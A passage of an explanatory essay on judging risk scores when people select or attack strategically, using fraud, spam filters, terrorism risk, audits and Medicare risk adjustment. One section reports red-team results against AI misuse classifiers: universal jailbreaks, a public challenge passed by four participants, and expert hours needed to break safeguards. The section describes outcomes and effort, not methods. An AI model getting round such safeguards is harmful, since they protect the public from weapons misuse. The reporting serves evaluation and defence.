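An evaluator who cannot settle on a value of α can start from the highest acceptable error rate and find the smallest α whose worst-case error rate does not exceed it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. The shop should check payments whose fraud rate is above 0.5%, so its certificate is 11%. Accepting the low band unchecked is the right policy if the sender cannot single out less than 11% of it. If the shop knew only the average fraud rate, it would have to use the bound v/α, and the certificate would be 20%.

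The evaluator must also specify which cases the limit describes. The referral site's own orders are all gift cards, so α is 1.1% and their fraud rate is 4.5%. But when the site makes gift-card orders ten times as common, the low band as a whole has a fraud rate of 0.5%, the same as at α = 11%. The shop would use the 4.5% rate to decide whether to accept the site's orders, and the 0.5% rate to decide how much money to set aside for losses across the band.

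### Estimating the worst case

The shop sees whether a payment was fraudulent, but not its true risk. If it ranked payments by outcome, the 90 frauds would come first, and the top 1,000 payments would have a fraud rate of 9%. This is v/α again, the right answer for a sender who already knows which payments are fraudulent. For a sender who sees only the score, the right answer is 0.1%. The evaluator therefore has to decide both which details the sender can see and how small a share of payments the sender can single out.

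The method of Li and colleagues has two stages. The shop divides its payments into, say, five parts, sets one aside, and uses the other four to train a model that predicts fraud from what the sender can see. It then uses the model to find the riskiest share α of the payments it set aside. It takes their average predicted risk and adds the average amount by which the actual outcomes exceeded the predictions, which in effect gives the actual fraud rate among these payments. The shop does this for each of the five parts and averages the results.

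The adjustment for actual outcomes lets the estimate's error shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the model of the risks improves more slowly. With 45 frauds among 1,000 payments, the 95% range is roughly 3.2% to 5.8%. At α = 0.1%, only 90 payments are left, and about four of them are frauds, which is too few for a useful estimate. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods need large samples, a selection limit well above zero and a model that learns the pattern of errors quickly enough.

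If the model ranks the payments badly, the estimate will usually be too low, because any other 1,000 payments have a lower average risk than the riskiest 1,000. A poor search for weak spots can therefore make the score look safer than it is.

Li and colleagues tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They chose α = 5% to match the size of the smallest group of patients who were aged 50 or over and of the same race. At that limit, the squared error was up to six times the average, and a plain linear model did about as well as more complex ones.

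They also tested whether the worst-case figure predicts how a model will do later. Four models that classify land use in satellite images were each about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. On those images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had a loss of 2.84, against 2.94 for DenseNet IRM. On images from Africa, where every model was least accurate, the CLIP model had a loss of 3.08, against 4.46 for DenseNet IRM. Choosing by worst-case loss would have picked the better model without any of the later data, which is encouraging. But this is one comparison of four models, and nobody chose the later images to make the models fail.

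The evidence is less clear when outcomes are rare. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) trained models on patient records using several methods meant to improve predictions for the worst-off group. None consistently beat ordinary training on all the data, but the estimates for small groups with few events were imprecise, so the study may have missed real differences.

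### What data alone cannot guarantee

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can guarantee the error rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Such a guarantee would hold no matter which cases an adversary selected. The paper studies intervals for numerical predictions, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A 95% interval may be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall, if it does better for older patients.

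When the features are continuous, the past data will almost never include a case exactly like the new one. The outcome might behave differently at that point, and no finite amount of data can rule this out. Earlier researchers proved that any method with a guarantee for every individual must give intervals of infinite average length.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee that applies only to groups above a certain size. To cover 95% of outcomes in every group with at least 10% of the patients, a doctor can use intervals that cover 99.5% overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5% ÷ 10%, or 5%. This is the same arithmetic as v/α, and it gives much wider intervals than ordinary 95% ones. The paper's main theorem is that no method can do substantially better if it must work for every such group and every distribution of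 the data.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for averages conditional on a case's features, such as the true risk η. A shop that wants to claim a worst rate below v/α therefore has to assume something about the pattern of risk or restrict the groups that senders can select.

Restricting the groups helps a great deal if the collection of groups is not too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups consist of everyone above a cutoff on some weighted sum of 20 features, the dimension is 21. When the dimension is far below α × n ÷ log²(n) for n cases, the method's intervals are close to the best possible of their kind. If the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, a slightly stronger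 version of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than for all groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, obtain exact guarantees for limited collections of shifts. They start from the fact that coverage is right for every individual if and only if it is right under every reweighting of the cases. They then require it only for reweightings built from a fixed list of functions. If the list consists of groups, which may overlap, the coverage is at least the target in every group, and exceeds it by no more than

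number of groups ÷ ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group).

With 20 groups, the excess for a group with 5% of the cases is at most 4 percentage points given 10,000 past cases, and at most 0.4 points given 100,000. A randomized version has no excess.

When a collection of shifts is too rich for an exact guarantee, Gibbs and colleagues estimate how far coverage will miss the target under each shift. In a simulation, these estimates closely matched the actual coverage. A lender could use the method to promise 90% coverage for self-employed applicants, applicants under 25 and people in both groups. The lender could also use it to estimate how far coverage might fall if brokers sent more applicants near a particular income.

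### Choosing a threshold when scores may be wrong

A limit on the calibration error can also change which cases an operator checks. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, judge a threshold by its worst-case regret. This is the most a user could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight, if the average calibration error is at most ε.

Let t* be the best threshold for a calibrated score, which is 0.5% for the shop. Measured as a fraction of the $200 that a fraud costs, the greatest regret from checking too few payments at threshold t is

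t − t* + ε, if t is at or above t*, and

ε × (1 − t*) ÷ (1 − t), if t is below t*,

as long as ε is small enough that no risk would exceed 100%. In the first case, the worst possibility is that every payment scores just below t and is riskier than its score by ε. In the second, a small share of payments score just below t and all of them are fraudulent.

The shop can also lose by checking too many payments. When the threshold t is at or below t*, the greatest regret from this is t* − t + ε, but it cannot exceed t*, because at worst the shop pays for checks and finds no fraud. At t*, neither kind of regret exceeds ε as long as ε is at most 0.5 percentage points. Moving the threshold in either direction would increase one of them, so the shop should leave it at 0.5%.

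If ε is above 0.5 points, the shop limits its regret by checking everything, which can waste no more than $1 per payment. The parcel thieves produced an ECE of 1.4 points, at which keeping the usual threshold could cost the shop up to $2.80 more per payment than the best policy. The thieves actually cost it about 71 cents more per payment than checking everything would have.

### Details that only the sender can see

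Suppose the shop does not record what is in the basket. Multicalibration on the groups it does record may leave gift-card orders scored at 0.1%. The two-stage method, using the same records, may find no variation in risk and estimate a worst rate of 0.1% at every selection limit. The true worst rate for a sender who can single out gift cards is still 4.5%. Only the v/α limit of 9% remains valid, because it does not depend on what the sender sees.

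Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the true risk for given features is the same in both populations. That assumption fails if the sender selects on a missing feature. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that changes in the risk for given features are especially common in tabular data, often because of missing variables. It therefore defines groups by outcomes as well as features. If a score is multicalibrated for these groups, almost no adjustment could improve it on any of the new populations, as long as the collection of groups includes the weighting that produces each population.

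Only a perfect score could meet that condition against a sender who knows which payments are fraudulent. The approach is more practical for a lender that has seen several past shifts, such as two recessions and a change of brokers, and wants a score that would have stayed calibrated through all of them.

An evaluator can report two figures, the estimated worst rate for a sender who sees the recorded features and v/α for a sender who might see anything. For the shop's gift cards, these are 4.5% and 9% if the shop records the basket, and 0.1% and 9% if it does not. A wide gap between the two figures is a reason to collect more data about the cases or to investigate some of them at random.

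### Frauds that did not exist before

The parcel thieves raised the low band's fraud rate to 0.89%, although every kind of payment in it started with a true risk of 0.1%. The score was already multicalibrated for every group of recorded features, and the estimated worst rate was 0.1% at every selection limit, so neither method gives any warning of this attack.

The v/α limit equals 0.89% at α = 11.2%, so the attack was as harmful as selection by someone who could recognize every fraud in the low band and single out 11.2% of its payments. But the shop could not have found that α by studying how well people can tell its existing payments apart, because the damage depended on how many stolen cards the thieves had and how many parcels they could intercept.

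A limit on the number of new frauds is more useful here. If a band has n payments and b frauds, and thieves can add at most k more, the worst rate is

(b + k) ÷ (n + k).

With 720 new frauds, the rate is 810 ÷ 90,720, or 0.89%. With 10,000, it is 10.1%. The shop might base k on the number of stolen cards for sale or on the largest attack against a similar shop, though both are rough guides to what a determined group could do.

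An attacker can also change the mix of cases and their risks at the same time, and neither Perdomo's theorem nor Kim and colleagues' covers this.

### Limits too loose to use

A very small selection limit makes the worst case useless. At α = 0.1%, v/α is 100% for the shop's low band, so the shop would learn only that the 90 payments a sender picked might all be fraudulent. The shop would need a fraud rate of 0.0056%, or five frauds in 90,000 payments, to bring v/α down to 0.5% for a sender who can single out 1.1% of the band.

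The result therefore depends heavily on how α is chosen. Li and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the field, or the size of a group that obviously matters, as they did for warfarin. These are reasonable ways to decide which patients a model ought to serve well. They are less suitable for adversaries, because the share of a band that a fraudster can single out does not depend on the size of any familiar group and may shrink as the fraudster learns. Reporting the worst rate for a range of selection limits, as in the table above, at least shows readers how much the result depends on this choice.

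Sometimes an operator can enforce a limit instead of assuming one. Suppose the shop caps referral orders at 1% of its low band and the other payments keep their fraud rate of 0.1%. If the site sends only gift-card orders, the band's fraud rate will be about 0.14%. If every referral order is fraudulent, it will be 1.1%. The cap works against new frauds as well as selected ones, but only when the shop can tell who sent an order. It would not affect thieves who order directly under many names.

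## View four: test against an attacker, check at random and audit

An evaluator who reports a worst case still has to guess how small a group thieves can pick out, or how many frauds they can add. Security engineers would rather attack the model themselves and report how much it caught at each level of effort. They think a probability estimated from past cases is little help in predicting what an opponent will do after seeing it and choosing the next case. They also favor checks that don't depend on the score, because knowing the score doesn't help anyone avoid them.

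### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, applied this thinking to spam. They pointed out that methods for coping with drift are not enough, because they do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

The filter weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the total is too high. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them if they cost less than the message is worth. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words. Each added word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, so the spammer will add at most about 20 words.

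For each message that arrives, the filter then calculates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. A message that looks innocent can now count as suspicious if it looks just as a disguised spam message would.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message is counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

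| | Spam missed | Honest messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, disguised spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects the disguise | 93 | 0 |

The spammer's attack raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 20% to 100%, while a filter that anticipated the attack missed 19%. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

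But the improved filter had a large advantage because it was given the spammer's exact costs and gains, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two values without settling, so a test at a single moment could have found either one. Words that the spammer added soon stopped being evidence of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became evidence of it again.

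### Performance at each strength of attack

A single error rate under attack means little unless the evaluator also reports how strong the attack was. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ask the evaluator to specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change. The evaluator then increases the attacker's strength step by step and plots the classifier's performance against it. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls this plot a security evaluation curve and recommends varying the attacker's knowledge as well.

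Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters on 10,000 emails. Without an attack, the filters performed almost equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. Differences appeared as the attacker changed more words per message. A logistic regression using 20,000 words did best at every strength of attack. But every filter let all the spam through once the attacker changed somewhere between 30 and 50 words, even with a threshold strict enough to block a tenth of the legitimate mail.

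They also tested a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint together. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, it normally lets in one impostor in 1,000. An impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face gets in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint gets in about 70% of the time. Many people had assumed that an impostor would need to fake both.

In a third test, the attacker tampered with the data used to train a network monitor to recognize normal traffic. One version of the monitor was slightly better when nobody attacked, but fell behind the other once about 1% of its training data came from the attacker. The other version hardly changed until that share passed 30%. Tampering like this is a problem for teams that keep refitting a model to live traffic, because each refit gives an attacker another chance to influence it.

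The shop can draw a curve for the parcel thieves, measuring attack strength by the number of frauds they move into the low band each month.

| Frauds moved | Miss rate | Fraud rate in the low band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.10% |
| 180 | 27% | 0.30% |
| 360 | 45% | 0.50% |
| 720 | 82% | 0.89% |

The low band becomes worth checking at 362 frauds. The shop still has to judge whether thieves could intercept that many parcels in a month, but couriers and other shops may be able to help.

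### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about whether anyone should put a probability on an attack at all. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. It estimates

risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences if it does.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a machine failure.

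Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might copy the defender's assessment and try whatever it ranks as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens, even if the experts ranked the attacks at random.

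Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by protecting against only A or only B, or to 200,000 by protecting against both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the attack more likely to succeed would protect only against B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's numbers. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.

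| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means defending against both. If the attacker can't learn anything more, this choice leads to 60,000 more deaths on average.

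Their last example is close to the problem of a calibrated score. In invented historical data, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, against 11% of 1,011 type B attacks. The defender therefore strengthens defenses against A. But the attackers know that some of them are well trained and others are not:

| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained attackers | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
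| Other attackers | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All attackers | 46% | 11% |

Type B is the easier attack for both groups. It looked harder only because the well-trained attackers had nearly always chosen A. If everyone now switches to B, the historical success rate of 11% predicts about 230 successes in 2,111 attacks, but the rates for the two groups imply about 1,030. The 11% rate was correct for past attacks, but the defender's decision changed who would carry out the next ones.

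In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) report Ezell's objections that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot take account of facts they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

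Ezell also cited a crisis-warning program whose standards included 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that program that found a simple model could nearly reach such targets by predicting that whatever happened last time would happen again. Such a model would miss the start and end of every conflict.

Brown and Cox are right that the formula can mislead, and that calibration on past attacks does not prevent this. Their examples do not show how often it misleads in practice, or that their alternative would do better with real budgets. They also accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, which narrows the disagreement. Analysts can represent terrorists' decisions as the defender's uncertainties or as decisions that the attackers make. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compare methods of both kinds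 on screening shipping containers for radiological material. The table of expected deaths also needs probabilities, but it has a separate row for each thing the attacker might know.

### Random checks set a floor

Suppose an airport can search 8% of its passengers. It searches the 6% with the highest risk scores and another 2% at random. Someone who knows that they score low then has about a 2% chance of being searched. If all searches were random, that chance would be 8%. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) concluded that the profile-based screening system that US airports introduced in 1999 was less secure than random searches.

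Whether purely random searches catch more attackers than the mixed policy depends on how many attackers know their scores. Suppose the scored searches would catch half of the attackers who don't know theirs, and that searching an attacker always finds the weapon. The mixed policy catches 51% of the uninformed attackers and 2% of the informed ones, while purely random searches catch 8% of both groups. Purely random searches catch more attackers overall only if at least 88% of attackers know that they score low.

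A shop trying to reduce its total losses would therefore usually do better with a good score and a few random checks. An airport may care most about the best-prepared group, since a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The minimum chance of being checked matters more for that group than the average chance.

The floor is more useful against people who try repeatedly. A thief who places 50 orders has a 64% chance of being checked at least once if the floor is 2%, and a 98% chance if it is 8%. Random checks also help the shop measure fraud among payments it would otherwise accept. But a check only helps if it detects the fraud. If a manual check misses half of the parcel thieves' orders, a floor of 8% catches only 4% of them.

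Checking everyone at the same rate wastes effort on people who had nothing to gain by lying. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik study an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on what people report about themselves, and the agency can carry out only a fixed number of audits. Its best policy is to audit, with equal probability, everyone above the threshold who could have got there by lying. If it audited one kind of lie less often, people would switch to that lie. The agency skips people who must be telling the truth and always audits a report that cannot be true.

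With 50 audits and 400 such people, each faces a 12.5% chance of an audit. In the model, people who are caught lose the benefit and pay a fine, so lying brings no expected gain when the fine is at least seven times the benefit. Working out who could have lied can be computationally hard, because it depends on which combinations of facts are possible. The problem is harder still when the agency has a fixed number of places to give out. Auditing recipients uniformly is then only approximately optimal.

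### When cheating stops paying

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the kind of game in which a lender publishes a scoring rule and applicants respond. For each feature that applicants can fake, the lender chooses how often to check it, and it also chooses the penalty for anyone it catches. When the cost of changing a feature rises in proportion to the change, faking that feature stops paying once

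chance of detection × stakes ≥ gaming rent.

The stakes are how much better off an applicant is if accepted than if caught. The gaming rent is what the applicant saves by faking instead of qualifying honestly, or the whole profit from faking if qualifying honestly isn't worthwhile.

In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so the stakes are 2. An applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. The rent is the difference, 0.4, so the lender needs to detect 20% of fakes. The applicant fakes the statement if the lender detects 5% of fakes, but earns the credential if it detects 40%. A feature that is easy to fake can therefore stay in the model if the lender can verify it often enough.

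The condition is much harder to meet for thieves. Suppose a thief spends $20 to steal a $200 order and has no honest way to get the goods. The rent is the whole $180 profit. If a caught thief loses only the goods, the stakes are $200 and the shop would have to detect 90% of the thefts. At a detection rate of 8%, the stakes would have to be $2,250, and a shop can rarely impose a penalty that large on someone who orders under a stolen name. Random audits are a better deterrent for borrowers and brokers, who have contracts and reputations to lose.

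Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion about audits at a uniform rate. Such audits deter the people with the most to lose, but raising the rate enough to stop everyone is usually not worthwhile. Some cheating will remain even under the best policy, so finding it does not prove that the lender is auditing badly.

#### A hard cap on inspections

Choosing what to audit becomes difficult when people have more than one way to cheat. Suppose one group of applicants can fake their income or their assets. If a lender audits only income, they will fake their assets instead. Another group can fake their assets or their address, and a third their address or their income. A lender that can audit three features deters all three groups by auditing income, assets and address. It would deter nobody if it chose three features and no group could fake more than one of them, because each group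 could still fake its other feature.

With a few features, the lender can compare every combination it could audit, but there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 features out of 40. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the general problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the well-known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. In their proof, the points are features, and each link is a group of applicants who could fake either of the two features it joins.

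The difficulty comes from combining a hard cap on audits with overlapping ways to cheat. An efficient method exists if the lender wants to deter cheating and can buy unlimited audits at a fixed price each. In that case, auditing one feature never makes auditing another less valuable, and algorithms can exploit this pattern. The pattern fails under a cap because adding one audit means giving up another.

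#### False accusations

Audits also lead to false accusations against honest applicants. In a simple version of the model, accuracy is highest when the lender audits just enough to stop the cheating. Further audits deter nobody else and only produce more false accusations. If the lender audits far too much, honest people stop applying.

The lender can get the same deterrence from frequent checks with mild penalties or from rare checks with severe ones. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply and 5% of audits on honest people wrongly find a fake. To cover a rent of 0.4, the lender could audit 20% of applicants with stakes of 2, which would falsely accuse 100 honest people. Or it could audit 4% with stakes of 10, which would falsely accuse 20 but punish each of them more severely. If the harm to each person grows with the square of the stakes, the total harm is five times as large under the severe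 policy.

A lender that does not bear this harm will prefer the severe policy, which costs less and turns away fewer good applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that someone who counted the harm to the falsely accused would choose more checks and milder penalties. A report on an audit program should therefore state how much cheating the program prevents, how many honest people it accuses, and what happens to them.

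### Misuse classifiers at AI companies

AI companies use misuse classifiers to block conversations in which someone seems to want help with things like making a biological weapon. Their reports usually give one kind of figure for ordinary traffic and another for tests by people trying to get past the safeguard.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for both ordinary conversations and attacks. On ordinary conversations, a version of the system meant for practical use raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. That figure mainly reflects the effect on honest users and gives almost no information about the miss rate. On automatically generated attacks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

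Expert testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened the practical version to a public challenge in February 2025, four participants passed every level within a week. The low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak therefore come from different systems, and combining them would make both systems look better than they were. For a newer system, described in January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and more than 1,700 hours of expert testing, which found one high-risk weakness.

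The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports how much effort a successful attack takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A figure for ordinary traffic would not have revealed this large improvement. But seven hours is not much for a determined group, and these times are for the institute's testers, who may be faster or slower than real attackers.

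### What a failed attack proves

A realistic attack that succeeds proves that the safeguard can fail at that level of effort. Biggio and colleagues caution that their results may be too pessimistic because they used perfect copies of faces and fingerprints, and a real impostor's copy would be less accurate.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If testers work for 3,000 hours without success, and we assume a steady success rate, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand outsiders who each spend ten hours could still succeed ten times. If the first to succeed shares the method, the others need almost no time. The rate may also not be steady, since attackers learn from their failures and from one another.

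Attackers can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe one who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose that each day the chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A tester who attacks on random days will succeed half the time. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after an average wait of only ten days.

Testing therefore gives an upper limit on the error rate only if real attackers are no more capable than the testers. The limits in the third view do not depend on anyone's skill at finding weaknesses, but they may be too loose to use. Random checks fall between the two because the shop can enforce the rate of checking itself, whatever the thieves know about its score, but must still find out how often its checks recognize a fraud.

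An honest test report from the shop might read: "Five testers who knew our scoring rule spent 40 hours each and placed 200 fraudulent orders. We accepted 30 of them." The 15% miss rate applies only to those testers and that amount of time. Even if the shop accepted none of the orders, it should report the 200 hours, because a thief with 2,000 hours might find something the testers did not.

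## Do actors find the cases a score misprices? Evidence from Medicare

The four views differ in how strongly they assume people select on risk that a score misses. If people seldom find the mispriced cases, a team can measure the score on real traffic and correct it occasionally. If they find them quickly, last year's calibration figure will be misleading, and the evaluator needs a forecast, a worst-case limit or an attack test. Medicare is a good place to look for evidence because its formula is public and the insurers who respond to it receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The government changed the formula in 2004, so researchers can compare who joined private plans before and after. An insurer gains when a score is too high, so the covariance between selection and true risk should be negative in Medicare.

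### A formula fitted on other patients

For each member, Medicare pays a private plan roughly a local base rate times the member's risk score. The score reflects how one year's diagnoses predict the next year's spending in traditional Medicare. The plan makes money on a member who costs less than the payment. Plans must accept anyone in their area who applies, but their choices of doctors, extra benefits and advertising affect who applies.

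Brown, Duggan and colleagues studied the change of formula in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (2014). The old formula explained 1% to 1.5% of the variation in spending between people. In 2004 CMS began to phase in a formula with about seventy disease categories, which explained 11%. But insurers could predict at least 20% to 25%, according to reviews of earlier research, so plans might still be able to recognize many people whose scores were too high.

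### Selection moves inside a disease category

Brown and colleagues illustrate their prediction with an example. A third of people are healthy, a third have cancer in remission, and a third have cancer and are receiving chemotherapy. A plan can spend money to aim its advertising and benefits at one type, and attracting only the cancer patients in remission costs more than attracting healthy people in general.

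| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of recruiting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment without risk adjustment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment with risk adjustment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

When Medicare pays plans the average cost of 8 for everyone, plans recruit healthy people and make 2 on each. The government overpays by 3 for each of these people, because they would have cost it 5.

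Medicare then starts paying by disease category. It pays 9.5 for anyone with cancer, the average of 6 and 13, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If plans kept the same healthy members, the overpayment would disappear. But recruiting healthy people now loses money, so plans recruit patients in remission instead. The government pays 9.5 for someone who would have cost it 6, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. The plan's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because these patients cost more to recruit.

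The overpayment does not have to rise. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12, plans still recruit the cheaper ones, but the overpayment falls to 2.5. Whether it rises depends on how much costs vary within a category, and in Medicare they vary more among people with higher scores. Brown and colleagues calculate that a plan that avoided the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2 would gain more than $5,000 per member on average, and more than $9,000 at a score of 5. At a score of 0.5 the gain could never exceed $3,500, because nobody costs less than zero. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, made the same point about the old formula: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

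Raising all payments weakens a plan's incentive to select patients. If Medicare raised every risk-adjusted payment in the example by 20%, a plan would make 4.8 by taking one person of each type without spending anything on recruitment, but only 3.4 by recruiting one patient in remission.

### Who joined after 2004

To test the prediction, Brown and colleagues used a government survey that follows about 11,000 people in Medicare each year and links their answers to their medical bills. Plans did not report members' costs to Medicare at the time, so the researchers compared what people spent in the year before they moved from traditional Medicare to a plan with what people who stayed spent. For the years before the new formula existed, they also calculated the scores it would have given people.

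| People joining plans, compared with people who stayed | Before 2004 | Change in 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $2,847 lower | $173 lower still |
| Average risk score | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Spending at the same risk score | $172 higher | $1,218 lower |

People who joined plans after 2004 had higher scores than earlier joiners, which closed about a third of the gap with people who stayed. Yet their spending was as far below average as before. (The $173 and $172 in the table are too small to distinguish from zero.) The new formula would have priced the earlier joiners almost correctly, but it overpredicted the costs of people who joined after it took effect.

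Only 464 people in the sample moved to a plan in the later period, so the $1,218 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about $30 to $2,400. When the researchers used CMS's official scores, which they had only for the later years, joiners cost $1,657 less than others with the same score, and the estimate was more precise.

Deaths provide a check that includes people who were already in plans. About 5% of the sample died each year, and death predicted spending even better than the new risk score did. Among people with the same score under the formula in use at the time, plan members' chance of dying was 0.3 percentage points lower than other people's before 2004 and 0.9 points lower afterward. The gap widened, as expected, but the change is only marginally significant.

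The best sign that enrollment followed the formula's errors comes from the disease category that combines breast and prostate cancer. The new formula paid the same for both, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less to treat. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join plans, and men did not. Brown and colleagues then split each of the ten largest disease categories by sex. After 2004, but not before, people in the groups that the formula overpaid for most were more likely to join a plan.

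Plans had the information to do this deliberately. They knew their own members' medical costs, which CMS did not, and they could target advertising using traits the formula ignored, such as ethnicity. For example, Hispanic people with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less than the formula predicted. The study had no data on how any plan used such information.

### Did the overpayment rise or fall?

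Brown and colleagues became more cautious about total overpayments between drafts. The abstract of the first version, *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (2011), reported that overpayments rose after 2004 and estimated them at $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8% of Medicare spending. The abstract of the 2014 version gives no total and reports finding no evidence that overpayments fell.

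The later version estimates an increase equal to about 9% of average spending per person, but more than half of that comes from general increases in Medicare's payments to plans during the same years. The difference in death rates implies that selection added $317 a person, or about 4%, but that difference is so imprecise that the true change could well be zero.

*How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion. Using a much larger data set covering 2001 to 2010, it found that Medicare's policy changes markedly reduced favorable selection, in which people who join Medicare Advantage plans tend to cost less than their scores predict.

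The different periods may explain part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues ended their analysis in 2006 because general increases in payments to plans soon became large. From 2007 to 2009, Medicare paid plans 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare would have spent, before counting any effect of selection. As in the example with the 20% rise, plans then had less reason to be selective about whom they enrolled, and their membership grew by 63% between 2006 and 2010. But timing cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Brown and colleagues report that MedPAC examined all Medicare enrollees in 2007 and 2008 and found almost as much selection at a given score as they had.

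Newhouse's larger data set deserves more weight on total selection than an estimate based on 464 people. Giving it more weight would not overturn the evidence from the disease categories, because total selection can fall even as people join in the categories where the formula is most generous.

### Refitting the formula on those who stayed

The Medicare evidence also raises a problem for recalibration, the first view's main remedy. CMS recalibrates the formula by refitting it to newer records from traditional Medicare. If the cheapest patients in a disease category have left for private plans, the remaining patients cost more on average, and the refitted formula pays more for that disease.

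In the cancer example, suppose half of the patients in remission join plans. The average cost of the cancer patients left in traditional Medicare rises from 9.5 to 10.7, so refitting the score on them raises the overpayment for each patient in remission from 3.5 to 4.7. If all the patients in remission join, the overpayment reaches 7. Every refit would look well calibrated on the patients who stayed.

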